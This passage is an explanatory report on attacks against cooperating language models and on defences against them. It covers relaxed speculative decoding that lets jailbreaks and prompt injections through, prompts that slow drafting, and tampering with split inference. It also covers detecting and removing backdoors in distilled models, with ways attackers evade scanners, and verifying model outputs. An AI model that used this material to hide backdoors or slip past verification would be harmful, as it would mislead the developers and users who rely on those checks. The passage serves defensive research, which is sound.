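| Target's probability, p | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of acceptance if proposed | 1/9 | 1 |
| Share of output from accepted drafts | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of output from replacements | 0 | 0.8 |
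| Final output | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The draft model proposes A nine times in ten, but A still appears in the output only one time in ten, as it would if the target worked alone. The attack only slows generation, because the target accepts 20% of the proposed tokens, which is the overlap between the two models' probabilities (0.1 + 0.1). If each token in a five-token draft has a 20% chance of acceptance, a round produces 1.25 tokens on average, compared with 3.7 at 80%. Drafting also takes time, so the pair could end up slower than the target alone.

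This protection works only if the reported q is true, which matters if the draft model runs on someone else's machine. A dishonest draft model could propose A every time but report that it had given A a probability of only 0.1. The ratio p/q would then be 1, and the target would accept A every time. To prevent this, the target can ignore the reported probabilities and treat every proposal as certain (q = 1). It then accepts A with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes B, so the output is correct whatever the draft model does. However, this also makes it reject more tokens from an honest draft model. The problem doesn't arise when the target always writes its most likely token, because it then accepts only drafts that match its own choice.

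### Relaxed checks

The exact rule rejects many harmless tokens, such as a synonym for the word the target would have chosen, so some systems relax it to gain speed. Suppose the target accepts tokens with probability min(1, 3p/q) and draws replacements as before. In the two-token case, it accepts a proposed A one time in three, so A makes up 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 of the output and B makes up 0.7. The acceptance rate doubles to 40%, but A appears three times as often as it should.

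Under this rule, no single token can become more than three times as likely as the target would make it, but a four-token phrase could become up to 81 times as likely. Some real rules lack even this limit. LossySD, one of six relaxed systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, adds a fixed amount to the exact rule's acceptance probability. If that amount is 0.1, the target accepts one in ten proposals of a token it would never generate. A hostile draft model that proposed a shop's name at 20 places in an answer would then have an 88% chance of getting it accepted at least once.

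In Zhang and colleagues' study, the attacks came from people who wrote malicious prompts, not from the draft models. Some used jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Others used prompt injection, which places unwanted instructions in material the model is processing. Small models resist such attacks poorly. The Llama draft model, with 1 billion parameters, withstood 10.5% of the jailbreaks, while its 8-billion-parameter target withstood 91.5%. A relaxed check of the draft model's output lets some of this weakness affect the answer.

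The table shows how much of the target's advantage over the draft model each method kept. A score of 0% means the pair did as badly as the draft model alone, and 100% means it did as well as the target alone. The relaxed figures are averages over the six systems, each run at settings from cautious to aggressive.

| Test | Qwen, exact | Qwen, relaxed | Llama, exact | Llama, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
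| Resisting jailbreaks | 102% | 78% | 91% | 68% |
| Resisting prompt injection | 92% | 70% | 98% | 76% |
| Programming | 95% | 87% | 93% | 81% |
| Mathematics | 100% | 93% | 98% | 92% |

Exact decoding should score 100% on every test, so its range of 91% to 102% shows roughly how noisy the scores are. Relaxing the check lowered scores by 22 to 24 points on the security tests and by only 6 to 12 on the others. For jailbreaks, the attack success rate rose from about 9% to 26% for the Qwen pair and from 16% to 34% for the Llama pair. A developer who tested only programming and mathematics could easily miss the drop in security.

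Relaxed decoding also added little speed on mathematics, where it made the Qwen pair 1.82 times as fast as the target alone, compared with 1.81 times for exact decoding. On jailbreaks, it raised the speedup from 1.05 to 1.54 times. Much of that gain probably came from accepting the draft model's compliant answers, which the exact rule would have rejected.

MARS, which accepts only the target's first choice or a close second, kept 99% of the Qwen target's resistance to jailbreaks, while SpecCascade kept 57%.

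Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SecureSD, applies the exact rule to the opening tokens and the relaxed rule to the rest. The opening matters most because it usually determines whether the model refuses. With one strictly checked token, the Qwen pair's average score on jailbreaks rose from 78% to 105%. The Llama pair needed four to recover fully. Neither setting slowed generation much. Resistance to prompt injection improved less, reaching about 90% with eight strictly checked tokens.

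An attacker who knows about this defence can try to delay the harmful part of the answer. The researchers applied the exact rule to the first 12 tokens and tested prompt injections that first made the model repeat the user's question. The Qwen pair resisted 60.5% of them, compared with 41.5% under relaxed checking alone and 62.5% for the target model alone. The researchers argue that a sound opening makes the target disagree with the draft model's later suggestions, so it rejects more of them.

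That test does not cover a draft model that an attacker has altered. Such a model could propose ordinary tokens at the start and malicious ones later. In a review summary, for example, an advertisement would normally come at the end, long after the strict checks had stopped. Applying the exact rule throughout would be safer, and these results suggest that it would slow generation only slightly on ordinary tasks.

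### Text that makes the models disagree

Even with the exact rule, an outsider can slow generation down. Three studies from 2026 tested short pieces of text that make the draft model's predictions differ from the target model's, so that the target rejects more drafts. The attacker needs a copy of the target model to prepare the text, but afterwards only has to get that text into the prompt.

The attacker in *Speedbumps* (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026) controls a document or web page that someone else asks a model to process. The attacker can use the same text for a whole type of task, such as summarising news. Across seven kinds of speculative decoding, the stronger version of the attack reduced the speed-up by 12% to 37%, depending on the task. In the worst case, the target model had to run 3.2 times as often for each token. When the models sampled their tokens instead of always choosing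 the most likely one, some attacks made speculative decoding slower than ordinary decoding.

*Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses, an average drop in speed-up of 48% to 52%. The attacker adds text directly to the end of a prompt. Some of the timings look doubtful. One system reportedly ran 3.26 times as fast as ordinary decoding while producing 2.48 tokens per run of the target. Each run should take at least as long as writing one token normally, so the speed-up should be no more than 2.48. The number of tokens per run, which fell by 27% to 29%, is probably a better guide.

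In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the average time per school mathematics problem from 26 to 42 seconds. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen target model and a half-billion-parameter draft model.

Under the exact rule, the target still determines every token, but the added text can change which tokens it is likely to produce. The size of this effect varies across the studies. In Wang and colleagues' mathematics test, accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 80.2%. When they reused the same text on other tasks, the share of correct programs fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and the summaries lost about four fifths of their overlap with the reference summaries. Sun and colleagues say their attack preserves answer quality, but in one of their tests, the perplexity of the answers rose from 2.5 to 49.2, which means the text had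 become far less natural.

To test this connection, Jones and colleagues penalised changes to the target's predictions while searching for the attack text. In most cases, the penalty restored 70% to 93% of the lost accuracy but removed 66% to 95% of the reduction in tokens per run, so most of the slowdown had come from changing the answer. The exception was a system whose draft model was entirely separate from the target. There the attack could mislead the draft model alone, and it still reduced tokens per run by 12% to 16% under the strongest penalty. Such an attack would be the hardest to notice because the user would see a normal answer.

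These attacks can slow generation only to a limited extent, since they can't remove much more than the speedup from speculative decoding. They also transferred poorly between target models in Jones and colleagues' tests. Those tests handled one request at a time, whereas commercial services process many together. There, speculative decoding provides a smaller speedup to begin with, but the work wasted on rejected drafts could also slow other customers' requests.

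Operators can monitor the acceptance rate. Wang and colleagues suggest turning speculation off when the rate falls well below normal for that type of prompt. The type matters because their models normally accepted more than twice as many tokens at a time on mathematics as on summaries. Monitoring would also expose a draft model that constantly proposes unlikely tokens, though a low rate could also mean the two models are a poor match. A draft model that interferes only rarely would hardly change the average.

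### Hints and adjusted logits

In other designs, the small model influences the answer without any test like the acceptance rule. Wang and colleagues' survey of small and large models describes SuperICL, which puts a small model's predictions and confidence scores into the large model's prompt. In LM-Guided CoT, the small model writes a chain of reasoning to guide the large one. The large model receives this text as part of its input and may or may not follow it.

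There is little direct evidence about hostile hints. Prompt injection is the closest comparison, because a corrupted small model could send an instruction in place of a prediction. Zhang and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter target models followed 17% to 18% of the injections even without a draft model. A system can block instructions by accepting hints only in a fixed format, such as one label and one number, but a corrupted model could still send a false label with a high confidence score. The receiver can run the large model with and without the hint to see where the answer changes, but it needs another way to tell which answer is right.

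A small model can also change the large model's logits directly. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) uses two copies of a small model, one with extra training and one without. At every step, it adds the difference between their logits to those of the large model:

adjusted logits = large model + (trained small model − untrained small model)

The large model gets much of the benefit of the extra training, although its weights never change. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the method closed 88% of the gap between the base model and its chat version. The owner of the small models can keep the training data private.

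A corrupted small model would have the same influence. Suppose the large model gives A a logit of 4 and B a logit of 0, so B has a probability of about 2%. If the small models' difference adds −3 to A and +3 to B, the totals become 1 and 3, and B's probability rises to 88%. The exact rule of speculative decoding would have kept it at about 2%. Wang and colleagues' survey lists a study of this risk, which examined how a 13-billion-parameter model's logits affect a 70-billion-parameter model's answers to harmful requests. The survey also lists methods that combine logits in the same way to make a large model safer.

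The receiver can see exactly how far each adjustment moves the probabilities, and can limit it. If each adjustment were limited to between -1 and 1, B would reach only 12% in this example. But the method is meant to change what the large model writes, so a limit also weakens legitimate adjustments. The large model's own predictions therefore can't serve as the standard, although they do in speculative decoding. A more practical check is to record where the adjustment changes the most likely token and have someone review a sample of those changes.

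### One model split across several machines

People can pool their computers to run a model that is too large for any single computer. Each machine holds some of the layers, processes the activations it receives and sends the results to the next machine. Activations are long lists of numbers with no readable meaning, so inspecting them doesn't show whether they are correct.

A checker can repeat a machine's calculation and compare the results, but it has to allow for small differences because processors add and round numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

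Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spots of Detection*, showed that an attacker can hide in this allowance. Their attacker controls one machine and knows the model's weights, but doesn't see the user's prompt or know the checker's method. The attacker measures how much honest machines differ and keeps its own changes within that range. It chooses changes that make the model end its answer almost at once.

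The attack reduced average success on mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks from between 71% and 98% to 3%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The researchers also tried four recent checking methods on three models. In 10 of the 12 combinations, the checker never identified the machine responsible. Sometimes it detected nothing. In other cases the deviation grew as it passed through later layers, and the checker either flagged an honest machine further along or could not identify any machine.

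Stopping an answer early is easier to notice than altering its content. Shi and colleagues cite a theoretical result that deviations within the allowance could steer a model towards any output the attacker wants, but their experiments cover only early stopping. Cryptographic proofs could establish what each machine computed, but are still too slow for models of this size.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a system for training models across many machines, better identifies which machine is at fault. Trusted checkers between the stages compare what each machine sends with a running average. When a checker flags a machine, it warns later checkers that any odd values may have come from upstream. The system scored above 90% on a measure that combines how many attackers it caught with how often its accusations were correct. Weak attacks sometimes got through but did little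 harm to the training.

That reassurance may not apply to attacks like Shi and colleagues'. The SENTINEL tests used changes such as random noise, reversed signs and outdated values, none designed to produce a particular output. Shi and colleagues found that an attacker can ruin an answer with a small, carefully chosen change, even when a random change of the same size would not matter.

A user who gets an empty answer can send the request again through different machines. Replacing one machine at a time might reveal which one is responsible, if the attacker interferes with every request. If the attacker changed the content instead, the user would have to compare complete answers from separate groups of machines, which at least doubles the computation. Groups with no attacker can also produce different wording because of rounding, so a mismatch alone would not prove tampering.

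## Can tests on the finished model reveal what it has inherited?

A developer who has trained a student on another model's output also has to test the student itself, because filters can miss a fault in the training data. The developer has no check as convenient as the one in speculative decoding, where the large model can compare every token with its own predictions.

Ordinary benchmarks rarely reveal a backdoor, because their questions almost never contain its trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models that followed a user's wrong suggestion almost every time the trigger appeared. They still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, the same share as without the backdoor. Guessing the trigger is impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases. Benchmarks also tend to miss a steady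 bias toward a shop or a politician, because it rarely changes a model's answers to questions that have a right answer.

Testers can run better tests if they have the model's weights or a clean model for comparison. Anyone can question a hosted model and judge its answers, but a tester with the weights can also read the model's activations or sample from it at any setting. A clean model shows which oddities are normal. For a student model, the comparison could be its own starting weights or a second student trained on another teacher's answers.

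### Questioning the student

Draganov and colleagues audited student models that had picked up a liking for Ronald Reagan through Phantom Transfer, their attack that hides a bias in harmless-looking short answers. They questioned the students in three ways. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the student over several turns and another scores the conversation. The second used forced openings, where the tester writes the first words of the student's answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and the student continues. The third was to ask four questions, including what the model's favourite thing was and where its loyalty lay. For the last two methods, GPT-5 read the replies and judged whether anything seemed wrong.

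They then repeated the audits on students that favoured Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan. The table shows how often the judge flagged something as suspicious. OpenAI's models don't allow forced openings.

| Student | Steady bias, direct questions | Steady bias, forced openings | Password, direct questions | Password, forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | – | 20% | – |
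| GPT-4.1 Mini | 100% | – | 10% | – |
| Gemma 3 | 100% | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Unpoisoned Gemma 3 | 30% | 40% | 10% | 40% |

Direct questions caught every student with a steady bias, but they also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. If five models in a hundred had such a bias, this test would flag all five and about 29 of the 95 clean ones. It would still be an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look. The judge was much worse at explaining what was wrong. It mentioned Reagan in 40% of the audits of GPT-4.1, 30% of those of Gemma 3, and none of those of the other two students.

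When the bias needed a password, the average detection rate from direct questions fell from 100% to about 28%. Most of the remaining detections came from Gemma 3, but the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism there, so something else may have caused them. The only clean model in the comparison was also a Gemma 3, which makes the figures for the other three students harder to interpret.

Petri hardly distinguished poisoned models from the clean one. On a 0-to-10 scale of how much attention a model deserves, the students with either kind of bias scored between 6.2 and 7.8, and the clean model scored 6.4. Telling Petri to look for favouritism or a backdoor did not help much.

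### Getting a model to repeat its poison

A tester with access to the weights can search for the trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner based on two observations. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples, and their internal behaviour changes when the trigger is present. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner samples text from the suspect model to try to extract some of the poisoned examples, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model.

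The Hacker News (2026) describes two effects of a real trigger. The model's output becomes much less random, because the trigger pushes it towards one behaviour. The model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens, also treats the trigger in isolation from the rest of the prompt. A tester can measure both effects without knowing what the attacker wanted the model to do.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, according to Khilar. AI News reports no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. The tested models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner mainly targets fixed phrases, so it could miss a trigger that varies or depends on context.

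Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the sampling step on a backdoor of their own. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ignores a request and quotes the villain Voldemort if the user gushes about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book has the title it does. That question would not have triggered the backdoor, and a clean model might also have written it.

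Haselhorst and colleagues sampled at one setting, while the scanner uses 510 by Khilar's count, so they did not test the whole scanner. Their trigger is also an attitude rather than a phrase, so there is no exact string to find. Still, the result suggests that a model can have a reliable backdoor that seldom shows up in its samples.

A distilled student could be even harder to scan. Some students trained by De Muri and colleagues and by Mansurov and colleagues acquired a backdoor without seeing the full trigger, so they had no poisoned examples to memorise. If the trigger consists of three common words, samples from such a student would contain those words, but rarely together. A tester would have to try combinations, and a list of 1,000 common words gives about 166 million sets of three. The sampling step would probably fail, although the later steps might recognise the trigger if someone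 supplied it. This is an inference from how the scanner works, not a test result.

Tests on the student look more promising if an attacker has planted prompts in the distillation data, because the student then trains on the complete trigger. If the teacher's weights are available, scanning the teacher also makes sense, because it trained on the poison directly.

### Comparison with an activation-matched model

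Haselhorst and colleagues' own method does not depend on memorised poison. It trains a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the imitation fails:

1. The tester chooses a clean public model, preferably from the suspect's family.
2. The tester runs the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer.
3. The tester fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce those activations. The prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.
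4. The tester runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

One of the two measures they used adds up the following quantity over all layers:

1 − cos(r, s)

Here r and s are the activations of the imitation and the suspect, treated as arrows. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way. If r is (3, 4) and s is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 and the layer adds 0.04.

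The method is useful because prompts close to the trigger also tend to score high. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects, nearly all written without a particular backdoor in mind. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored highest, and a group about obsession with other fictional worlds also scored high. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but together they would give a tester a good idea of what does.

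The table shows how many standard deviations prompts stood above ordinary prompts in six of the twelve models tested. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't activate the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns romantic with distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Slants policy advice to federal employees | 7.0 | 3.7 |
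| Repeats a hateful phrase after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Answers harmful requests after a memorised string | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Censors Chinese political topics (DeepSeek) | 0.9 | −0.3 |

A tester who doesn't know the trigger has to rely mostly on the much less dramatic results like those in the last column. If the trigger is a meaningless string, it has no related subjects to probe. In the model that answers harmful requests, groups of harmful requests rose to the top of the ranking. This showed that someone had probably tampered with the model's refusals, but not which string disabled them.

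Haselhorst and colleagues give no false alarm rate for clean models. About 26 of the 518 groups will rank in any model's top 5%, even if nothing is wrong. They did find that the groups related to one backdoor mostly did not rank high in models with a different one, so the method isn't simply picking the same strange prompts every time. But a tester with a clean model would still see a ranking and might wrongly conclude from it that the model has a backdoor.

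They also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. The Voldemort backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time, down from 100%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor without sacrificing it. That seems too optimistic. In the 48% case, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where a tester who read only the top ten would miss it, and a backdoor that works about half the time could still be useful to an attacker.

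A developer who has distilled a student is well placed to use this method because the student's starting weights can serve as the clean model. The method works better when the clean model closely matches the one being tested. When Haselhorst and colleagues tested two Qwen models against a Llama model, the triggers' scores fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and few relevant groups made the top ten. However, the method would not find a steady bias, because the clean model would learn the bias along with everything else and the difference would disappear. Direct questions worked best on that kind of fault, so the two tests complement each other.

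### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method never runs the suspect. It needs the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and about six clean models fine-tuned from the same base. One of these serves as a reference. Subtracting its weights from the suspect's gives a matrix of changes, ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method computes

salience(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

where x(k) is the input that the token normally gives to that layer, measured on the base model. The result is large if fine-tuning has strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.

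Ranking tokens by salience alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token's salience with its usual value in clean models:

z(k) = (salience(k) − clean average) / clean standard deviation

Suppose a common token has a salience of 30, and its average in clean models is 29 with a standard deviation of 2. Its z is 0.5. A trigger token with a salience of 6 has a z of 10 if its clean-model average is 4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The method takes each token's highest z across the early layers and reports the token with the largest value.

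Khilar finalized the procedure before testing it. On 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model, it identified one of the trigger's tokens every time. A tester who knows one word of a short trigger phrase can then try likely completions on the model.

The same score can show whether a model has a backdoor, if the tester flags any model that scores above the highest-scoring clean model. At first this rule flagged two of six clean models, both of which had been trained with smaller steps than the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the rule flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate.

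An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. Khilar added a penalty to the backdoor's training that kept the trigger's salience low. The backdoor still worked every time and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change, but the method no longer identified the trigger in either of the two designs tested. The trigger still ranked first in some individual layers, so reporting one candidate per layer might recover it, probably with more false alarms. Another successful attack left the early layers untrained and filled them with random noise, so that the backdoor formed in layers the method doesn't examine.

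The largest model tested had half a billion parameters, and one training example in eight contained the trigger, far more than most attackers would need. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than guessing at 7 billion. None of these tests involved a student that had inherited its backdoor through logits. The method might suit a trigger made of common words, since it scores each token separately and each of those words has some effect on such a student, but that effect may be too weak to detect.

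Methods that search a model's internals for unusual components may miss backdoors that reuse ordinary ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 24 billion parameters that switch to French or German when the input contains a trigger. They identified the ten attention heads (small components that carry information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for writing that language normally. Between three and six heads were on both lists, so the backdoor had largely reused the model's ordinary language components. It is still unknown whether harmful backdoors do the same. Another reason for caution is that the tools in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* recovered triggers based on meaning from toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

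Detecting a backdoor as it activates may be easier than finding its trigger in advance. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that read a model's activations and rated a triggered prompt as more suspicious than an ordinary one over 99% of the time. These classifiers worked without being given the trigger, but they can detect the backdoor only once someone uses it.

### Comparing teachers and students

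A developer who still has the teacher can look for an inherited fault more directly by giving teacher and student the same inputs. A behaviour that both models show, but that the student did not show before distillation, was probably inherited. The student needs its own test even if the teacher passes, because distillation can amplify faults, as it did with the advertising bias in Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments.

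A tester who suspects a particular trigger should try it in several places in the prompt, because some of the students that Sumit and colleagues trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt mostly ignored it in the middle. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), however, found that position made little difference in its backdoored models and that other trigger words often worked as well as the original, which would make testing easy if it held generally.

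A reference student, trained on the same prompts without the teacher, shows what a model can learn from the prompts alone. Sumit and colleagues tested this comparison and the previous two, but on backdoors whose triggers they knew.

Because the reference student learns from human answers, it will differ from the distilled student in style and in how often it refuses, even if the teacher is not compromised. Training a second student on an independent teacher's answers, with the same prompts, starting weights and settings, could avoid this problem. Draganov and colleagues did something similar when they trained students on answers from both Gemma 3 and GPT-4.1. The teachers clearly differed, since GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective dataset in favour of Stalin. But the researchers were measuring an attack, not auditing an unknown model, so we can only infer how well the comparison works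 as an audit.

Comparing two students' answers should work well for a steady bias. If one student names the same politician in 48 of 50 answers and the other never does, the tester can find the problem without knowing where to look. The comparison might also reveal a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. One of De Muri and colleagues' students answered in French 1.7% of the time without the trigger, which would mean about 17 French answers to 1,000 English questions. A student of a clean teacher would give almost none. If a behaviour appears in one answer out of a hundred, the tester needs about 300 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

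A backdoor that affects answers only when its trigger is present would stay hidden unless the prompts happened to contain that trigger. The two teachers could also share a fault if their developers had trained them on the same poisoned web pages or bought answers from the same supplier. The comparison is also expensive, because the developer has to collect a second full set of answers and train a second student.

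### Removing backdoors that nobody has found

Some backdoors will escape every test, so a developer might try to remove them without finding them. Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) asked whether removing a known backdoor also removes others.

The researchers used six models from three families, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Each model had eight backdoors, which made it switch to French or German, turn positive or negative, write only in capitals or only in lower case, or produce one of two fixed sentences. To remove one backdoor, the researchers briefly trained the model on ordinary text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted in 1% of the documents. The text after the trigger continued normally, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then tested the other seven backdoors.

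In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing either of the two backdoors that changed letter case. Removing one of the fixed-sentence backdoors left the French one almost intact. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no effect, so the models were not simply forgetting.

The fixed sentences were the hardest to remove, and still appeared almost every time after the researchers had removed any of the other kinds of backdoor. Sumit and colleagues planted a backdoor of this sort, a fixed refusal, but students that inherit a refusal through logits may word it differently, which could make it easier to remove.

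Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removed a second when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as removing the second directly. The more similar the two changes were, the less often the second backdoor worked, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models. The second backdoor kept working until the changes were similar enough, then quickly failed.

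The researchers suggest that defenders could plant and then remove harmless backdoors, in the hope that this would also remove an attacker's. One of their models provides some support. It had French and German backdoors from its original training, and both weakened when the researchers removed a lower-case backdoor they had added later. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a similar strategy.

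Every trigger in these experiments was three rare words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. A backdoor triggered by common words or by a topic might survive the treatment. An attacker could also design a backdoor whose removal requires unusual changes. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the treatment worked, because the model behaves normally on ordinary prompts before and after it.

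## Can a provider prove which model and which training produced what it sends?

Tests on a finished student model can miss what it has inherited, so a developer may also want evidence from whoever supplied the teacher or the data. Providers can offer evidence for four claims, and proving one doesn't prove the others.

| Claim | What can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The file arrived as the sender made it | A digital signature | The sender's file was already poisoned |
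| The named model produced this output | Rerunning the model, or a proof of inference | The named model is poisoned |
| The developer trained the model as declared | A proof of training | The declared data are poisoned |
| The model has no hidden behaviour | Only scanners and behavioural tests, and only partly | The model has a trigger that nobody tried |

### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since the holder of a key signed it. The sender's software computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if even one byte changes, and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the file. Standards bodies such as NIST and ISO have standardised signature schemes (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*). A provider can sign model weights,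 adapters and datasets with the same tools as any other file. If it also signed each answer, and the developer rejected answers without a valid signature, a relay could not rewrite an answer unnoticed.

A provenance record adds a history of how a file was made. C2PA, an open format from an industry coalition, attaches a signed manifest to a file. The manifest lists who made the file, how and when, and which source files (called ingredients) went into it. If the ingredients have manifests too, a reader can trace the history back through them. Camera makers and image generators already use C2PA. It is mainly for media, but it can cover other files by hashing their raw bytes. A manifest for a distillation dataset could name the teacher and the source of the prompts, which would help a developer judge the risk of subliminal learning.

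However, a manifest is only a signed statement. A seller who collected answers from a cheap model can name an expensive one, and the signature will still be valid. Balan and colleagues describe a similar weakness with photographs. Editing software can sign an image again after changing it, so an attacker who compromises the software can forge a signature for any image. They also point out that current pipelines can't fully verify how raw data is filtered and selected for the final training set. An attacker could add or drop examples at that stage without breaking any signature on the original files.

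### Why honest runs disagree

Running a named model again and comparing outputs may not show whether it wrote an answer, because the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model and got 80 different outputs. The model always output its most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the differences, and nobody had tampered with anything.

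The same rounding that helps attackers hide when several machines share a model can also make an honest provider's output vary. The order in which a processor adds numbers depends partly on how many other requests it is handling, and a different order can round differently, so the logits vary slightly from run to run. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one is chosen. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may change too. A verifier who treated every mismatch as tampering would therefore accuse honest providers.

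Special software can remove this variation on fixed hardware, and a verifier could then check for identical output. But providers use different processors and software, so a verifier has to decide how much difference in output is normal.

### Rerunning with the same random numbers

DiFR, short for divergence from reference, measures that disagreement token by token. Its main version works like this:

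1. The provider declares the model, its numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed, a number that determines all the "random" choices.
2. To pick each token, the provider's software adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to every token's logit and takes the highest total. The same seed always gives the same random numbers.
3. The verifier runs its own copy of the model once over the prompt and the finished answer, and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
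4. The score at each position is the verifier's highest total minus the total for the token that the provider sent. It is zero if the two agree.
5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with scores from honest machines.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the provider's logits are 2.00 for "good" and 1.50 for "fine". The seed gives random numbers of 0.30 and 1.10, so the totals are 2.30 and 2.60 and the provider sends "fine". The verifier's hardware rounds differently and produces logits of 2.01 and 1.49, for totals of 2.31 and 2.59. The score is the verifier's highest total minus its total for the word sent, which is 0 here because "fine" still ranks first. If someone had replaced the word with a shop's name, with a logit of −6 and a random number of 0.50, the score would be 2.59 − (−5.50), or 8.09. Rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals,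 but the score is then close to zero.

At each position, the verifier continues from the text the provider actually sent, so an early mismatch doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison. Over 98% of tokens matched between honest machines.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models. The table shows results for the hardest one, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a batch of tokens from a faulty server scores higher than one from an honest server. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

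| Tokens in each batch | Wrong seed | Weights compressed to 4 bits | Compressed working memory | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

A verifier can detect large changes within a few hundred tokens. The small change in temperature was hard to detect because the honest comparison group included different processor types, which widened the range of normal scores. When the verifier and provider used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the smallest changes.

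Whether a verifier detects a change also depends on how it combines the scores. In one simulation, a bug replaced 1% of the model's choices with a random pick between its two most likely tokens. Averaging the scores failed to reveal the bug in the Qwen model, but counting only the rare, very large scores identified it perfectly from 10,000 tokens. An attacker who changes a few words in long answers would leave the same kind of trace, so a verifier looking for poisoning should check the very large scores as well as the average.

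A simpler test measures only the average probability of the provider's tokens. A provider running a compressed model can defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. This didn't work against DiFR, because the seed leaves the provider almost no freedom in choosing tokens.

The altered models in these tests were compressed versions of the declared one, and none had a backdoor. On ordinary prompts, a model with a backdoor might differ from the original less than a 4-bit copy does, so the verifier might need many more tokens to detect it, or a prompt that contains the trigger. The researchers also did not test speculative decoding. They suggest a server using it would have to record whether each token was an accepted draft, a replacement or the extra token at the end of a round.

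### Honest faults in real services

Verifiers will often find mistakes rather than attacks. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug stopped the system from choosing the most likely tokens, so Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or wrote code with obvious syntax errors. Some companies that serve the open model Kimi K2 matched the reference version only 61% to 72% of the time in tests that roughly measured how the model uses software tools.

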